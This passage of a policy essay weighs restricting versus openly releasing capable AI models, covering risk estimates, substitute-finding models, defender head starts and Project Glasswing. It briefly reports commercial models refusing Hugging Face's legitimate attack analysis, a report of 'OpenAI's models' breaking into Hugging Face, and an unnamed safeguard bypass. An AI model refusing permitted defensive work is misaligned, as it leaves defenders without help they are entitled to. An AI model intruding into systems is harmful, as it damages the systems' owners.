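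### Describing an attacker before the test

Zhang argues that developers should write down exactly which attacker they are concerned about before they test a model. Medical researchers similarly publish their analysis plan before a trial, so that they can't choose a more convenient question after seeing the results. The case is strongest for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw after misjudging the likely attacker.

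Zhang proposes six attributes, each with several levels:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time available

The word "novice" covers at most the first two. Righetti's non-expert attacker also works in a group of no more than five people, with a basic home laboratory and a budget of $10,000 to $1 million. Active Site's volunteers had similar skills but better equipment and no need to hide. Describing people in this much detail would make it obvious that the trial answers only part of Righetti's question.

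The six attributes leave out motive, so they can help a developer judge who could succeed with a model but not how many people would try. This is also the largest gap in Righetti's evidence. More detailed profiles could also make a developer too confident that its tests cover every kind of attacker, when there may be kinds it didn't think of.

Even with a good profile, tests would still be better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

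### False precision and decisions that cannot wait

The main objection to estimates such as Righetti's is that they look like measurements, when nobody has observed a rate of 0.15% a year and doing so would be almost impossible. If the true annual risk were 0.15%, the chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind would be 98.5%. If it were 1%, the chance would still be about 90%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore be almost no help in telling which rate was correct.

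The reviewers also disagreed more than the medians show. For some factors, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's, so at least one of the two ranges must have missed the true value. Even the result about who accounts for most of the risk is sensitive to the estimates used. If PhDs' willingness were 3 per million a year, the top of Righetti's range, PhDs would account for about two-thirds of the risk even with AI coaching.

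Experts who have all read the same papers and studied the same few attacks may share a mistake, as most of the survey's respondents did about the pace of AI. Asking more of them and averaging their answers reduces individual errors but not shared ones. People who agree to take part in a study of AI and bioweapons may also be more worried about the subject than other biologists, which would skew the average however many took part.

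Righetti replies that companies and governments have to decide anyway. A developer that releases a model without special safeguards has in effect judged the added risk to be small, whether or not anyone wrote down a number. When the factors in an estimate are explicit, a critic can say which one is wrong and see how much changing it matters. In Righetti's simulations, for example, raising science graduates' success rate alone to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only the share willing to try to 1 per million left them below 33,000. Changing both raised the figure above 100,000, so a study of ability alone would miss most of the danger.

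This reply is convincing for cheap measures. Righetti estimates the added harm from AI coaching at about $100 billion a year, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and prevented a fifth of that harm would be worth having even at the low end of the range, where it would prevent $2 billion of harm a year, so nobody would need to estimate the risk exactly before adopting it.

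The reply is weaker for expensive measures. If a restriction prevented all the added harm but cost $50 billion a year in lost research and other benefits, it would be well worth the cost at the central estimate but not at the low end. The range also rests on Righetti's judgement, so the true figure could lie outside it.

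## Whom restricting access delays

A company that withholds a powerful model cannot keep the ability from everyone else for long. Whether the delay makes people safer depends on who has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the delay separately for different groups.

### Three groups

Commey's sophisticated adversaries include state agencies and organised criminals, who can steal a model, copy its behaviour through its public service or switch to a foreign one. Opportunistic adversaries use whatever is cheap and easy to get. The scattered defenders, such as software maintainers and hospital security staff, would use the model for protection but often cannot get around a restriction.

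Suppose a developer withholds a model, and members of a group find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ a year. The share of the group that has one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. He chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. Opportunists have a rate close to zero.

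| Group | Has a substitute after one year | Would gain the ability from open release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39% |
| Scattered defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Almost none | Almost all |

Restricting a model gives sophisticated adversaries an access advantage over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster, as they do here. Open release would remove that advantage, but it would help opportunists most. The case for release therefore depends on how much harm opportunists would do and how much protection the model would give defenders.

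If a model is more useful for attack than for defence, releasing it can help attackers more than defenders, even when most attackers already have a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, only 14% of sophisticated adversaries still lack a substitute after a year, compared with 61% of defenders. But the model is five times as useful to the adversaries, so release adds slightly more to attack than to defence. Dangerous work in biology may resemble this, because few defenders need the ability and they can't quickly fix the weaknesses it exposes.

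Under the model's assumptions, each group finds substitutes independently. But in 2026 an important substitute was open-weight models, which become available to everyone at once, typically four to seven months after comparable closed ones. Any advantage one group has over another then comes from being able to use them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which a state agency can easily afford but a small hospital cannot. However, both the hospital and an opportunist could pay a hosting company to run it.

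Safeguards can also delay defenders who do have access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused, apparently because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This is one case, and nobody has published how often such refusals happen. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards and having a vetted model ready as a fallback.

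### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. This protects people only if the defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year, and the head start lasts τ years, Commey derives the chance of success as

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

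where λ is the rate for sophisticated adversaries. As an illustration, suppose defenders need six months on average, so that μ is 2, and the head start lasts half a year. With λ at 0.95, the chance is about 52%.

| Defenders' deployment rate | Head start | Chance of protection in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a year | Half a year | 52% |
| 2 a year | One year | 64% |
| 2 a year | Unlimited | 68% |
| 4 a year | Half a year | 74% |

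Doubling the defenders' speed helps more than doubling the head start. Even with an unlimited head start, a defender working at the slower speed has only a 68% chance of finishing in time, because adversaries may find a substitute first. The formula describes a typical defender among those selected, so a high chance does not apply to an organisation that never received the model.

### No policy is best everywhere

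Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. At his baseline values, a defender-first release narrowly beats publishing the weights with safeguards. He then tries 2,048 combinations of values for 13 uncertain inputs.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% |
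| Permanently controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With narrower ranges, controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations, and with wider ones in 32.3%. The share also rises from 2.5% when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range to 38.2% when it is in the highest.

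Safeguards on open weights do well in the comparison, although skilled users can remove them. Commey assumes that they still deter many opportunists and only slightly hinder legitimate users. If removing them becomes easy for anyone, much of that benefit will disappear.

### Limit the spread or prepare for it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They propose tracking advanced AI chips as governments track enriched uranium, protecting model weights from theft, and checking the identity of customers who want dual-use abilities. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

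They do not expect to keep models from rival superpowers. Stopping every form of espionage could take years, they argue, and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They worry more about published weights, because terrorists could use them indefinitely. Their plan therefore does not depend on stopping states from finding substitutes, but open-weight models that terrorists can also download are a serious problem for it.

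Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts the danger but objects that any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap to reach. She imagines a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium each year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

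Toner's alternative is for society to prepare during the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability. Governments and companies can gain more time by delaying open release for a limited period or by predicting the ability earlier. If tests give three months' warning before the ability first appears, and comparable open-weight models follow six months after it appears, society has nine months to prepare. Toner suggests using this time for measures such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. She warns that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once or somebody finds a way to make published models suddenly more capable.

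Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than her description of them suggests. She describes them as wanting to prevent the spread of AI abilities indefinitely, but they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and gives policymakers time to strengthen society. The main remaining difference is how much intrusion each would accept to get a longer delay.

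*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to reduce harm once an ability has spread. Society can make harmful use harder or less attractive, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For an attack on a power grid, this could mean international agreements to prosecute attackers, better security and plans for rapid repair. These roughly correspond to reducing N, P and h, respectively, in the product for expected harm. Better adaptation also lets society accept more open AI at the same level of risk.

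Preparation can start late if companies do not tell governments what their models can do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) notes that official testers examined models only before external release and could not track those that companies used internally. If AI also speeds up AI research, more of the buffer could pass before governments know it has begun.

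Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who developed the marginal-risk approach with others, prioritize resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that malicious people can ignore licensing rules. A society that relies on restricting access is exposed when model weights leak or training becomes cheaper. Controls on dangerous biological materials, by contrast, work whether an attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

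The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that open tools have helped defenders before. It points to automated programs that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and they became standard defensive tools. This is a good precedent for AI that finds flaws, but a weaker one for an agent that also plans and carries out a whole attack.

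Supporters of open weights add that independent users can protect systems a central team would overlook, because they know different programs, languages and local conditions. Commey includes this benefit in his model but says it still needs evidence, because wider access adds protection only if people actually use the AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend pursuing open release cautiously and being ready to change course.

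Resilience also has a practical weakness, because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government has a poor record of providing either. A government that rejects restriction in favor of resilience but then does not fund resilience is left without the protection of either policy.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes making each model's release depend on evidence that its risks are manageable. But if one company withholds a model it considers too dangerous to release, a competitor can still publish an equally capable one, so such a rule would need common standards across countries.

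### What Project Glasswing fixed

The best-documented case of releasing a model to defenders first began on 7 April 2026. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but withheld it from general release because attackers could use it to exploit software flaws. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits (Quartz, 2026).

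The model quickly found more flaws than people could keep up with. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Verifying, reporting and patching them had become the slow part. By October, Anthropic's own scans of important software had turned up over 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

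VulnCheck's critical *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Maintainers could not have fixed most of these flaws, because Anthropic had not yet reported them. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but that were not marked as fixed. By that measure, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

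Even the 4% figure could badly understate the project's effect. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws Anthropic reported, not any that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many flaws the project has fixed in total.

For open-source software, though, the pace looks far too slow. If maintainers had received the reports three and a half months earlier on average, fixing 4% in that time would correspond to a deployment rate of about 0.15 a year. With a half-year head start, Commey's formula would then give about a 6% chance of protection in time. This crude estimate leaves out the further delay before users install a patch.

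The head start has also largely ended. In November, seven months after the project began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's test networks. Attackers with enough computing power can now search for many of the same flaws without needing access from Anthropic.

More access to AI would not by itself solve the shortage of people who can check and repair software. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans, but VulnCheck argues that this shifts the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not real vulnerabilities. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to check AI-found flaws and send the important ones to the right defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no results on repair times or harm prevented.

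### How far governments can reach

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* says the order reportedly came after someone found a way round the safeguards. On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 1 July international access to Fable returned with stricter safeguards.

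The order delayed people who relied on Anthropic's service. Businesses lost the models in the middle of their work, and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. But the order could not stop a state from using its own model, or anyone from using weights they had already downloaded. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 fifteen days after Fable returned.

American restrictions can affect foreign open-weight models only indirectly. As Commey explains, chip export controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. China regulates public AI services within its borders but cannot recall copies of models that people hold abroad. A government could forbid local companies to host a foreign model. This might deter some opportunists, but it would also burden law-abiding defenders, much as the encryption export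 rules did.

Stronger control would therefore need cooperation between the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is possible because neither country wants terrorists to have these abilities, and they point out that the United States helped Russia secure nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. China could also decide to restrict its companies' releases for its own reasons, for example after somebody used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. Countries that rely on Chinese open weights as insurance against American restrictions would then lose access to newer models from both countries.

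### Power in a few hands

The more effective a restriction is, the more it matters who still has the ability. The June order showed that one government could cut off users around the world within days, without publishing its criteria. That government has since set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release, and some developers have reportedly let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*.

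Amodei is worried about small groups causing destruction, but "likely substantially more so" about people using AI to seize or keep power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. AI systems that did this work instead would remove that limit. He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, which by implication include his own.

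Amodei still favors a good deal of restriction. He wants to deny advanced chips to China and to supply AI to the armed forces and intelligence services of democracies, with firm limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda. This could stop one government from gaining overwhelming power, but it gives other governments more power, so its safety depends on whether those limits hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor spreading control more widely. They argue that restricting access makes many services depend on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all. They also argue that it leaves only researchers at a few companies with the access needed to study safety properly. These dangers can arise even if no one has bad intentions.

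Commercial interests make it harder to judge a developer's reasons for restricting a model. Closed access protects subscription income, so a company may prefer more restriction than the public needs. A company can also gain from releasing a model too freely if the harm from misuse falls on other people. Commey therefore warns against treating a developer's preferred policy as a guide to the public interest.

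Heavy-handed restriction may also lead other countries to build substitutes sooner. The United States degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived its old one, together spending tens of billions of dollars. If governments respond to the June order in the same way, the world will have more independent suppliers of AI, and any later restriction will delay fewer people.

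Open weights only partly reduce the concentration of power. They let a small country run a model that nobody else can switch off, but they don't provide the chips to run millions of copies. The large-scale surveillance and autonomous weapons that Amodei fears depend heavily on that computing power, so publishing models would do little to stop a state that already has the chips.

### Evidence that could settle the question

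Better data could show whether a given restriction does more good than harm. Nobody has yet measured how long each group takes to find a substitute, how many attackers appear only because of an open release, or how often early access leads to working protection. Commey lists these among six missing quantities.

| What to measure | Finding that favours restriction | Finding that favours wider access |
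|---|---|---|
| Attacks after an open release | Many new attackers cause serious harm with the model | Most harm comes from groups that already had a substitute |
| Defenders' use of a head start | Repairs reach most users before attackers catch up | Excluded defenders could have fixed much that selected ones missed |
| Refusals of legitimate security work | Rare, and quickly corrected | Common, especially in emergencies |
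| Use of control over access | Published rules, outside review and quick correction of mistakes | Unexplained cut-offs, or exclusion of rivals and critics |

Investigators could start with two events in 2026. Anthropic's most advanced models were unavailable to most users for at least 19 days in June, so investigators could compare attacks and repairs before, during and after that period. They could also look for attacks that used Kimi K3.1 Pro after its weights came out in November. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of access, because other models were available and attackers' methods were changing quickly. But a large effect on opportunists might still be visible.

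An open release is less dangerous to a society that can withstand an attack, so evidence on preparation also matters. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the outcome to protect, identifying the capacities a society needs to achieve it, and measuring them. Useful measures for hacking would include how quickly hospitals install patches and restore their systems. Those for biology would include how quickly a country can detect an unfamiliar disease and distribute protective equipment.

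This evidence should come fairly quickly from hacking, because attacks and repairs happen every day. In biology, waiting for attacks would be reckless, so governments must rely on experiments with novices and exercises that test their defences. Evidence about the abuse of concentrated power may also come too late, since a government that has used AI to silence its opponents can hide the evidence. Outside review of restrictions therefore needs to begin while people are still free to challenge them.
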